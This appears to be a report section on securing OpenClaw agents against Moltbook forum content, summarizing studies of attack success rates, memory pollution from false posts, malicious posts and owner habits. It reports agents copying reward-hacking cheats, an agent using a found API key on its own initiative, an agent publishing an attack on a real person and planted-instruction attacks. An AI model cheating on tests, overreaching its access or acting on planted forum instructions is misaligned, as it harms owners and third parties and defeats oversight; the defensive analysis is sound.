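Tests with adaptive attackers are more informative. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest a large improvement since 2025, but an attacker allowed 100 adaptive attempts still succeeded far more often than one allowed a single attempt. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one published how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. An owner choosing a model should look for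 that figure as well as the rate for one attempt.

### Six products built on OpenClaw

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues compared OpenClaw with five products derived from it: Zhipu's AutoClaw, Tencent's QClaw, Moonshot's KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw. They ran 205 test cases in 13 categories, which follow the stages of a break-in. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

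| Stage of the attack | Cases | OpenClaw | Range across all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information about the target | 14 | 71% | 50–100% |
| Obtaining tools for the attack | 14 | 0% | 0–71% |
| Getting in | 11 | 18% | 0–64% |
| Running malicious code | 12 | 0% | 0–58% |
| Keeping access after a restart | 20 | 5% | 0–25% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 10 | 20% | 10–70% |
| Avoiding detection | 28 | 14% | 14–57% |
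| Stealing passwords and keys | 14 | 0% | 0–86% |
| Exploring the computer and network | 29 | 55% | 48–83% |
| Moving to other computers | 12 | 8% | 0–67% |
| Collecting private files | 11 | 9% | 9–55% |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0% | 0–80% |
| Causing damage | 15 | 20% | 13–33% |
| **All cases** | 205 | 19% | 16–55% |

MaxClaw had the lowest overall rate and QClaw the highest. The high rates for gathering information are less alarming because many of those cases used ordinary maintenance commands, such as listing network connections, and an agent that refused them all would be of little use.

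The later stages matter more to an owner. QClaw sent data out in 12 of 15 cases, while OpenClaw, KimiClaw and MaxClaw never did. But 15 cases is a small sample, and a product that sends data out 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

Some of the spread comes from the models. In these results, for example, OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 mini and QClaw on Claude Sonnet 4. When Wang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, the model that KimiClaw uses, attacks succeeded in 50 of the 205 cases on OpenClaw and 84 on KimiClaw. Attempts to move to other computers succeeded in one of 12 cases on OpenClaw and eight of 12 on KimiClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around the model, including how readily that software continues through a chain of steps.

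Changing OpenClaw's model from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi K2.5 had a smaller effect, raising the total from 40 to 50. There was only one comparison of each kind, and the products have changed since April. Still, someone using a derived product has good reason to run the checks on it, even if OpenClaw has passed them.

### How a sound setup decays

A setup that passes every check in January can fail in June without any obvious mistake by the owner. New skills add instructions and sometimes network access, and an update can change a skill the owner has already read. Each "always allow" click may be reasonable, but the list of approvals grows unless someone removes old entries. Scheduled jobs keep running after the owner has forgotten why they exist.

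Temporary exceptions often become permanent. An owner may connect the container to the internet to install one program and never disconnect it. OpenClaw also has a debugging switch that removes the safety wrapping from incoming Gmail text, and the security audit warns if someone leaves the switch on.

Updates can change defaults, as when OpenClaw widened access between sessions. Switching to a cheaper model can make the agent easier to manipulate without changing any permission. The agent's store of private data also grows as memory files and transcripts build up, and the sandbox folder can collect copies of files the agent has worked on.

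OpenClaw recommends running its audit regularly and after changes to the settings, but sets no interval. This schedule would suit an agent that runs every day:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| After adding or updating a skill or plugin | Update the inventory and repeat the file, web page and command checks |
| After an OpenClaw update or a change of model | Repeat every check and run `openclaw security audit --deep` |
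| Every week | Read the heartbeat file, the scheduled jobs and new memory entries, and search for the markers |
| Every month | Remove "always allow" permissions that are no longer needed, run the audit, and repeat the file and email checks |
| Every three months | Replace keys and confirm that the old ones fail, delete old transcripts and sandbox copies, and change the markers |

The owner should keep the results, with dates and version numbers, somewhere the agent can't edit. If a check that passed last month now fails, the owner can use them to narrow the search to what has changed since then.

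## How far these measures keep forum talk from becoming action

A forum post has no effect outside the forum until an agent or a person acts on it. For the example agent, getting from post to effect takes up to five steps. The agent reads the post, then treats it as an instruction, adopts its aim or believes its claim. It may save that instruction, aim or claim to a memory file or its heartbeat list. Later it calls a tool, and the call changes something, such as a file, a mailbox or what other people can read.

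| Step | Measures that can break it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the post | Leaving out the Moltbook skill, or moving it to a separate forum agent | The same text in an email or on a web page |
| Taking it up | A model that resists planted instructions, written rules | Whatever the model fails to resist |
| Storing it | Memory and heartbeat files that the agent can't change after reading outside text | Effects within the same session |
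| Calling a tool | Fewer tools, scoped credentials, a container | Misuse of the tools that remain |
| Changing something | Confirmation gates, network limits | Harmful actions that the owner approves |

The owner has the least control over whether the agent is influenced by a post, because that happens inside the model. Most research on Moltbook examines the posts, so it can show what agents are likely to read but not what they do afterwards.

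### How a false post reaches the owner

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows the whole route from forum talk to action. The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook and let five OpenClaw agents browse it during their heartbeats. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. False posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, promoted invented cryptocurrency services with hidden weaknesses, or cited academic papers that do not exist. None of the posts gave the agent an instruction. The researchers then asked the agent a related question, as an owner might.

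When asked in the same session, the most easily influenced agent repeated the false claim 61% of the time if a forum moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it. The comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and an attacker can fake agreement by registering several accounts. An agent with a sceptical personality repeated the claim only 17% of the time.

The claim had to reach the agent's long-term memory to affect a later session. The table shows how this depended on what the user asked the agent to save. In the first two columns of results, the agent read only the false post. In the last column, it browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was false.

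| Request before the session ended | Saved the claim | Repeated it in a new session | Repeated it after browsing 20 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 4% |
| Save what you learned today | 40% | 24% | 11% |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% | 7% |
| Review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 18% |

The last column is closest to ordinary use. Its highest figure is eight of 45 runs, or about 18%, across five agents and nine false claims. Access to web search reduced that figure to 11%. The zeros in the top row are encouraging, but OpenClaw can also save notes without being asked, for example before it shortens a long conversation.

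Zhang and colleagues used a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. Developers have since proposed removing heartbeats from the conversation record when they produce nothing to report. This would leave less forum text in the conversation, but the agent would still read the posts in its main session.

A container or a scoped credential does not block this route, because the harmful output is an answer the owner asked for. The owner may then install the flawed software version without the agent having misused any tool. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the heartbeat in a separate session and recording where each memory came from, though they tested neither. Splitting the work between a forum agent and an assistant gives stronger protection if the forum agent's notes have no field that could hold the claim.

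### What agents read on Moltbook

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for posts that might prompt other agents to act. They counted cue words in each post and divided the count by the post's length. The cues included commands such as "do", "use" and "run", words such as "should" and "must", and phrases such as "how to". They classified any post that scored above zero as action-inducing, a total of 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%).

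Since one cue word is enough, "You should read this poem" counts as action-inducing, just like a command that downloads malware. A request for agents' passwords does not count if it contains no cue word. The 18.4% therefore measures how often posts contain cue words, and is a poor guide to how many are dangerous.

Manik and Wang also used keywords to sort 5,712 comments. Most comments fitted none of their categories. Among the others, approval was more common than warnings, and insults were rare. Posts with cue words drew a larger share of warnings and slightly less approval than other posts, which they interpret as agents regulating one another. But a comment containing a word such as "risky" could count as a warning whatever it was about. They also had no data on whether any agent acted on a post or heeded a warning, so an owner shouldn't rely on warnings from other agents.

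In *When Agents Talk* (June 2026), 10a Labs looked more directly for manipulation, using a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.28% of them harmful. This is close to Manik and Wang's figure only by coincidence, since the two studies measured different things.

| Label | Share of posts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 12.88% | False authority, urgency, fear, demands for obedience |
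| Toxic | 3.70% | Harassment and insults |
| Malicious | 1.48% | Scams, theft of keys, harmful commands |
| Harmful, not classified further | 0.22% | |

Manipulative posts are the largest category and the least reliably labeled. When experts checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may include too many posts. Two accounts that seem to have had the same operator published 7,179 spam posts in one day, equal to about 17% of the harmful total.

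The malicious label is more trustworthy because a security specialist reviewed those posts. Some contained a command to download an unknown file straight into the agent's skills folder. Others offered free access to Claude through an outside server, whose operator could have read everything the agent sent to the model. This material often appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and automation. An agent that read 25 randomly chosen posts in one visit would have about a 31% chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

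That estimate depends heavily on the classifier. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, used similar categories on a larger collection of posts and comments, and labelled 7.2% of them malicious. They also found that Moltbook's voting system did little to penalise harmful content. The ten accounts that produced the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

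Both studies are good evidence that an agent on Moltbook will regularly encounter hostile text, but neither measured whether these posts changed what any agent did or how often they led to harm.

### Who steers the posts

Willison thinks most of the dramatic talk repeats science fiction. "Most of it is complete slop," he told the New York Times, as he recounts in *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*. When one bot posts about whether it is conscious, the others reply with scenarios from their training data. He also warned that people can coax these agents into malicious behaviour.

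People also prompt many of the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many. An agent posting on its heartbeat should post fairly regularly, but an owner who tells it to post right away interrupts that rhythm. For 9,838 accounts with at least five posts each, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

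By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral episodes, including the lobster religion and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

Li used Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown to check the method. Afterwards, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular posting and attentive owners, though an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write or request the posts.

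An agent can also post irregularly without human involvement, for example by checking the forum every four hours but posting only when it finds something to discuss. Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during the period Li studied. For both reasons, the 54.8% is a rough estimate. Li also found no significant association between the timing and promotional or other content markers.

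Moltbook steers agents through the instruction files they download. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived versions of these files with activity on the site. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had little effect until it became an explicit step in the heartbeat instructions. After Moltbook added a rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community, promotional posts of this kind in that community fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day.

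Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that "hard constraints" work and soft guidance does not, but some of their hard constraints were only written instructions. The cryptocurrency rule, for example, was a sentence in the skill file, and cryptocurrency posts made up 53.1% of posts in the main community after another change on 25 February. Moltbook limited new agents to three posts on their first day, but they averaged 3.57, so it evidently did not enforce that limit strictly. For an owner, this means that a specific written step influences an agent more than general advice does, but is still not an enforced limit.

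*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that tested owners' written rules. The experiment ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and varied the model, the personality file (`SOUL.md`) and the operating rules (`AGENTS.md`). Under the stricter rules, an agent had to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity before taking it.

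Personality had the largest effect, with the average length of posts and comments ranging from 9 to 261 words. The operating rules mainly changed style and choice of topics. One agent with loose rules and memory asked questions more than three times as often as the other agents in that part of the experiment. The agent with strict rules and no memory took part in 11 communities, the most of any agent.

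The experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows that an owner can shape how an agent talks. They measured what the agents wrote and where, but not whether the rules prevented unsafe tool calls, so the results don't show that an owner can control what an agent does. They also ran only one agent in each configuration, so some differences could be due to chance.

### Scott Alexander's test and the 1 March strike

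In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether agents' posts have real causes and effects, setting aside whether the agents mean what they write. Is an agent that complains about working on a cryptocurrency site actually working on one, and does it complain more when the project goes badly? If a religion on the forum forbids tool calls on the Sabbath, do its members stop using tools even when their owners need them?

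After Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander judged it "not too real yet". Agents had founded religions and political movements but abandoned most of them almost immediately. He suspected that the few lasting projects depended on human guidance, fixed prompts or unusual software. He also attributed the failures to the limits of Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Newer models can work on much longer tasks, so this limit is less reassuring than it was in February.

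Alexander found a small case in which one agent's post led another agent to act. The first agent offered $1 in cryptocurrency for a review of its human owner's project, and at least one other agent seems to have written a review and received the money.

A proposed strike would have tested more clearly whether forum talk becomes action. An agent called ClaudeAlliance suggested that agents switch to open-source models for 24 hours to put pressure on AI companies, and the organisers provisionally chose 1 March. Two other agents had offered to join when Alexander wrote about it. He said that even a small strike would move him towards considering Moltbook real.

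There seems to be no published report that the strike took place, or that anyone checked and found it had not. Posts on Moltbook fell by 48% around that time, from 33,868 a day to 17,616, but this isn't evidence of the strike. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to a new instruction not to post "just because it's been a while". Their figures for the later period also begin on 5 March, and an agent that switched models for a day could have kept posting.

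For the example agent, joining the strike would have meant changing the model it runs on. An owner can make that impossible, however persuasive the appeal, by preventing the agent from changing its own settings. This includes blocking changes through the shell, which might otherwise let the agent edit the settings file.

### When agents copy one another

A post can influence an agent by example even if it contains no instruction. The best evidence for this comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming tasks. Each agent was given a problem with a faulty test and could pass the test only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

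When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no reviewer, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

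The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped when nobody had approved the cheat. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no one warned them, 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once the team record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

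These results show that other agents' behavior can change what an agent does, but they don't measure how often this happens on Moltbook. In Vaid's teams, every agent faced the same problem, and the shared record contained a working solution that the system had apparently approved. Moltbook agents have different tasks and give each other little attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads.

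Evidence on how feedback affects agents on Moltbook is mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that upvotes and comments had almost no influence on the content of an agent's later posts. In *MoltNet* (2026), agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts moved away from their stated personalities. Both findings can be true, because an agent may post more without imitating its most popular posts. Both studies measured what agents wrote, not their use of tools.

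Starting a new session may limit this kind of influence. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem came with an empty record. This gives owners another reason to keep forum visits out of the main conversation.

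### Attackers, adopted aims and owners

An agent may act on a post because an attacker planted an instruction, because the agent has adopted or formed an aim, or because its owner wants it to. The owner's measures work better in some of these cases than in others.

Avoiding the lethal trifecta stops attackers from stealing data, but it gives less protection against an agent's own aims. Suppose an owner blocks all untrusted content but lets the agent read private files and send email. This agent doesn't have the trifecta, but if it formed a harmful aim on its own, it could still email the files to a stranger.

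Least privilege limits what an agent can do, whether it is following an attacker's instructions or an aim it has adopted. But the agent keeps the permissions its job requires, and it can misuse those. Vaid's agents cheated by submitting code, which honest agents also had to do, so removing that permission would have stopped the work.

Neither approach stops an owner who wants a harmful result, because the owner decides what the agent may do. Alexander looked for the prompts behind Moltbook posts and found people who had told their agents to go viral or post something provocative. Another owner's agent left comments across the forum trying to trick other agents into shutting down. The owner said the agent had started doing this on its own, but Alexander did not believe this.

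Only an outside check can restrain such an owner. The model may refuse, or the forum may block the account. Moltbook began requiring agents to solve an arithmetic puzzle before their posts became visible, but the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% over the next week. The puzzle didn't stop the spam, though it may not have caused the increase, because Moltbook loosened its rules on following other accounts at the same time.

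### An agent that can only post

An agent whose only tool is publishing can still harm people. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. Shambaugh described it in his blog post *An AI agent published a hit piece on me*. Wilson and colleagues cite his account when they discuss agents that become hostile after rewriting their own personality files.

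An attack like this requires only public information about a person and somewhere to publish. The trifecta doesn't cover it because nobody steals data, and Meta's Rule of Two also permits an agent that can only read and post. The target never chose to run the agent and has no control over its permissions.

The owner can make the personality file read-only, as Wilson and colleagues did for all 13 of their agents. That prevents an agent from becoming hostile through changes to the file, but not through its model or a post. A confirmation gate would be more reliable for posts about real people. Letting a forum agent post without approval may be safe for its owner's data, but it doesn't protect the people the agent writes about. An owner who doesn't want to review posts can let the agent read the forum without giving it a key that allows posting.

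Posting can also reveal secrets. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days. Their software searched for text in the format of a secret and found API keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets, though some of these may have been examples or made up. A genuine recovery phrase would let any reader take the money in the wallet, even if the agent that posted it had no access to payments. The surest protection is to keep such secrets out of the forum agent's files and conversations.

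Posts could also affect future models trained on web text. When Brach and colleagues trained a small model on Moltbook posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training it on the same amount of Reddit text reduced the score to 21.4%, so most of the decline was not due to agents having written the posts. An individual owner can reduce this effect only by having their agent post less.

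### The example agent before and after

In the original setup, one agent reads Moltbook in its main conversation and has email, a browser and a shell. The revised setup uses the separate forum agent and assistant described earlier, and a script passes only short, fixed-format notes to the assistant. The assistant drafts emails for the owner to send, runs commands in a container without a network connection, and can't change its own settings.

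| Post on Moltbook | Original agent | Revised setup |
|---|---|---|
| A command to install a "memory upgrade" | Could run it on the home computer and expose saved passwords | The forum agent has no shell, and the assistant never sees the command |
| An appeal to strike | Could ignore the owner's mail, email contacts and add the strike to its heartbeat list | The forum agent could post its support or stop writing notes |
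| A false claim that a software version is safe | Could save the claim and repeat it to the owner weeks later | The claim cannot fit in a note to the assistant |
| A request for the agent's secrets | Could publish private mail or keys | The forum agent could reveal only its Moltbook key and what it has read on the forum |
| A call to attack a named person | Could search for the person, email them and publish an attack | The forum agent could still publish an attack unless posts need approval |

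In most rows, the revised setup works even if the forum agent believes or obeys the post. The exception is the attack on a named person, which the agent could carry out by posting, the one thing it has permission to do.

The owner can still turn forum talk into action by following a link in the morning summary and running the "memory upgrade" command on the home computer.

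## Why hobbyists leave these measures out

An OpenClaw owner who changes no settings runs an agent without a sandbox or confirmation gates. No one seems to have asked a representative sample of owners whether they change the defaults, or why not. The best evidence comes from Reddit posts, scans of the internet and studies of people who use coding agents. Owners may not know about the measures, find them too much work, or dislike how they affect the agent. They may also have kept the defaults without thinking, stopped reading the confirmation prompts, or decided that the benefits are worth the risk.

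### Whether owners have heard the advice

For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit communities related to OpenClaw, covering January to July 2026. They found 162 posts that reported a concrete security concern and added 180 security issues from the project's GitHub page. They counted 521 weaknesses, since one report can describe several. Of these, 35.3% were access failures, such as exposed gateways and overly broad permissions, 18.4% were exposure of sensitive data, and 16.7% were injection.

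The comments under the 162 posts contained 543 suggestions for making an agent safer.

| Suggested measure | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Least privilege and access control | 27% |
| Isolation, such as containers | 17% |
| Monitoring and auditing | 14% |
| Checking skills and plugins | 12% |
| Managing credentials | 10% |
| Human approval | 10% |
| Network limits | 10% |

Many of the suggestions were specific. One commenter recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that could only create pull requests, and another a container with read-only permissions. Hobbyists therefore share this advice, as do security researchers.

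The study doesn't show how many people follow this advice. Someone who recommends a container may not use one, and most readers leave no comment. The 162 posts were less than 1% of the total, so an owner who visits these communities for ideas could easily miss them. Akhond and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds and do not treat them as a measure of how common the problems are.

Some owners lack the background to judge the risk. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, written between 31 January and 26 April 2026. In one post, a user with no coding knowledge asked how to let the agent open programs and work by itself, as other people's agents did.

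Technical knowledge is not always enough to judge whether an agent is secure. In the user study *Are You Sure?* (2026), people with technical expertise were good at judging how well an agent performed, but wrongly took good performance as a sign of security. The participants who noticed attacks had started with less trust in the agent and were likely to have seen AI make mistakes. Explaining prompt injection to owners may therefore do less to make them cautious than one bad experience with AI.

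### The work of setting limits

Installing OpenClaw and connecting its accounts is already hard for many people. These tasks were the main subject of 11.6% of the posts that Ma and colleagues classified, and one user who had finished said it was "still annoying as hell to setup."

Another user listed four extra jobs needed to secure the agent: making the gateway accept only local connections, turning on the sandbox, writing lists of forbidden tools, and isolating the process with Linux's service manager. An owner has to do all this before the agent does anything useful. Ma and colleagues found that people mostly decided at installation what the agent could access. That is also when a new owner knows least about what it will need.

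Keeping an agent secure takes work after installation too. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April 2026, over 10 of them critical. The developers had fixed many of these, but owners are protected only if they install the fixes.

The effort involved probably explains why few people would build a two-agent system with a script between the agents. But `ask` mode takes only one change of settings, so effort is a poor explanation for leaving it out. The main drawback of `ask` mode comes after setup, when the agent keeps stopping to ask.

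### What the agent loses

Ma and colleagues identified what each user cared about in a post, such as autonomy, cost or privacy, and whether the user's experience had met that concern. Experience met the concern in 76.1% of posts about time saved or lost and 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its tasks, but in 29.4% of posts about the work of supervising the agent.

Some owners responded to good results by giving the agent more access. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Another asked how to stop a Mac Mini from showing permission prompts for tasks the owner had already given the agent, and assumed the prompts meant something was set up wrong.

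Owners were happier with limits that needed little attention while the agent worked. One kept a single rule that "nothing sends without a human", and another ran the agent on a rented server so it could not reach personal files. Both willingly gave up some convenience, which suggests that owners object mostly to repeated interruptions rather than to the limits themselves.

The percentages are shares of posts, not people, and one enthusiast can write dozens of posts. A language model assigned the labels, and people who post about an agent may be unusually pleased or annoyed with it.

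Limits can also remove an agent's ability to improvise. Willison describes an OpenClaw agent that received a voice message, converted the audio with a program on the computer, found an OpenAI API key and used it to have the recording transcribed. A container without that key would have prevented this. But an agent that can find and use a key on its own initiative can also do so on an attacker's instructions, so an owner who blocks key theft also loses some useful improvisation.

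### A safer default that did not last

Many owners may have accepted the default permissions without considering alternatives. OpenClaw, for example, runs commands without approval by default, which the project calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX is user experience).

In March 2026, the developers briefly tried a narrower default. Version 2026.3.2 gave new local installations a tool profile called `messaging`, which left out the tools for running commands and working with files. The owner could still turn them on.

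CoClaw (2026), a site that covers OpenClaw, argued that the change broke the product's basic promise that the agent acts when the user asks. One user complained on GitHub that the agent could no longer run commands or read or write files, and had become a chat-only assistant. Another asked the agent to read a file and learned that it no longer had a tool for this. The fix recommended in the discussion was to switch the profile to `coding`, which restored the tools. CoClaw's *OpenClaw Not Using Tools After the Update?* called the problem common and gave instructions for the same switch.

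The developers then made `coding` the default themselves in OpenClaw's *fix*, which explains that new setups should keep the file and command tools without getting the unrestricted `full` profile.

This is the clearest evidence of how people responded to a safer OpenClaw default, and it shows that at least some of them undid it. It doesn't show what most owners did, because people who were content with the `messaging` profile had no reason to report a problem. But the developers reversed the default under pressure for a useful agent, so later owners got the broader tools without asking for them, including those who would never have complained about the safer default.

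There seem to be no published figures on how many owners turned on the stronger controls in version 2.0, so the improved software is not yet evidence that owners behave differently.

### Exposed gateways

Unsafe defaults can't explain every unsafe setup. OpenClaw's gateway accepts only local connections by default, and the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Yet on 31 January 2026, Censys found 21,639 gateways that anyone could contact. Less than a week earlier, it had found only about 1,000.

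Other counts soon went higher. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed gateways in the first 24 hours of scanning. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the company's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

Published counts are good evidence that tens of thousands of gateways were exposed, but they don't show whether public warnings changed what owners did. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% after the warnings, but it compared counts from two different scanners. The earlier count was SecurityScorecard's 135,000, and the later one was 63,070 live gateways in Censys data on 31 March. Censys's own count rose to that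 figure from 21,639 in January, though its two searches used different terms. *ASTELD* cites more than 500,000 for late March.

Censys found that most of the exposed gateways it could reach still required a token for access. The token gives less protection if the software behind it has a known flaw, and SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the installations it observed as vulnerable.

Some owners exposed their gateways without meaning to. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to mistakes in Docker settings, to running OpenClaw on rented servers, and to explicit choice. About half of the gateways in the March count were on the cloud services of the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The owner of a rented server has to reach the agent over a network, and the easiest way is to open the gateway to everyone.

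Closing the gateway removes the agent from these counts but does not change its permissions. An agent that scanners can't detect may still read strangers' email while it has access to a shell and its owner's passwords.

### Getting used to the prompts

Habituation is the gradual loss of attention to something that keeps happening. The best data on it come from Claude Code, because Anthropic can see how users set their permissions. Besides approving 97% of the prompts they see, many users arrange not to see them. Around June 2026:

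- 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks
- 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks
- 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command

Anthropic reports that 5% of the standing permissions allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

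Users still paid attention to some of what they were asked to approve. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. But users also care whether the agent has understood the job, and they can check that by reading a plan.

Anthropic released these figures to support its move to automatic checking, but other research has found similar results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

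*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the collection includes only cases where something went wrong, it doesn't show how often turning approvals off leads to damage.

OpenClaw owners may behave differently from these users. Programmers usually keep their projects in version control, which lets them undo a bad edit, and they often watch the agent work. A sent email or a leaked password is harder to undo. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which a personal assistant needs. Another finding was that 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects, so hobbyists may be less careful at home than they are at work.

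By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking, so an owner who has kept the defaults can't have grown tired of its command prompts. Habituation helps explain why some owners enable approvals and later disable them or stop reading them, but it can't explain why others never enable them.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how organisations get used to breaking their own safety rules. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA gradually accepted the damage as normal.

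In December 2025, Willison recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger that applied the idea to AI. Rehberger argued that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, see that this usually goes well, and then reduce human oversight. He wrote that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

A month later, Willison applied the idea to people running OpenClaw, which he had not dared to install himself. He expected them to keep taking bigger risks "until something terrible happens", and this kind of software was his pick for the most likely cause of a Challenger-style disaster.

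An owner's own experience is a poor guide to how safe a setup is. Suppose a badly protected agent has a 1% chance of causing a serious loss each month. After a year, about 89% of owners will have had no serious loss, and each of them could honestly recommend the same setup to a friend. If they also add a new permission every few months, their past record is an even worse guide to their current risk.

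Vaughan's idea fits some owners better than others. She described organisations that had a rule and slowly relaxed it, but many hobbyists started with broad permissions and had no rule to relax. Ma and colleagues found users who kept giving their agents more access, but those users may have done so because they discovered new uses, not because nothing had gone wrong.

Publicized failures have not obviously slowed adoption either. The malicious skills on ClawHub and Summer Yue's deleted emails both made headlines in February 2026, yet owners were still creating millions of agents a week by mid-year, according to the OpenClaw foundation.

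### The car negotiated by email

Leaving out protections can also be a reasonable choice. Willison cites AJ Stuyvenberg, whose OpenClaw agent bought him a car by negotiating with several dealers over email, as an example of what people gain. Mason says Stuyvenberg told the agent to research fair prices on Reddit, get quotes from eight to ten local dealers and use the quotes against one another. OpenClaw Hunt's *AI Car Negotiation Agent* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of $4,200 for the saving.

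The task needed all three capabilities in the lethal trifecta. The agent had to have access to private information, such as the buyer's contact details and the quotes from rival dealers, read replies from strangers, and write back. Limiting it to known senders would have kept it from reading the first reply from a new dealer. If it could only write drafts, the owner would have had to send every message himself, which would have brought back much of the tedium he wanted to avoid.

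If the negotiation had a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the expected loss was $100, far less than the reported saving. But nobody knows the real probability, and the loss might not be limited to money. People also publicise their successes more readily than weeks when an agent achieved nothing.

However, negotiating for a car does not require access to years of private email. The owner could have given the agent a new mailbox, used only for the purchase, and a maximum price. The agent would still have had all three capabilities, but a dishonest dealer could have extracted only the maximum price, the other quotes and the buyer's contact details. This setup would have taken a few minutes and kept nearly all of the benefit. The case is therefore a good argument against following the trifecta rule literally, but it gives little reason to abandon least privilege.

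Other owners defend the risk more generally. A discussion of one owner's essay, *A sane but bull case on Clawdbot / OpenClaw*, quotes the argument that "all delegation involves risk", including delegation to human assistants. This is true, but a planted instruction that works on a popular model may work on many agents at once, while an email that fools one human assistant will not usually fool thousands of others. A commenter in the same discussion questioned the benefits, asking why anyone would need an agent to track holiday rental prices or list what is in a fridge.

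The agent also puts other people at risk, because the owner's mailbox contains messages from friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to let an agent read them.

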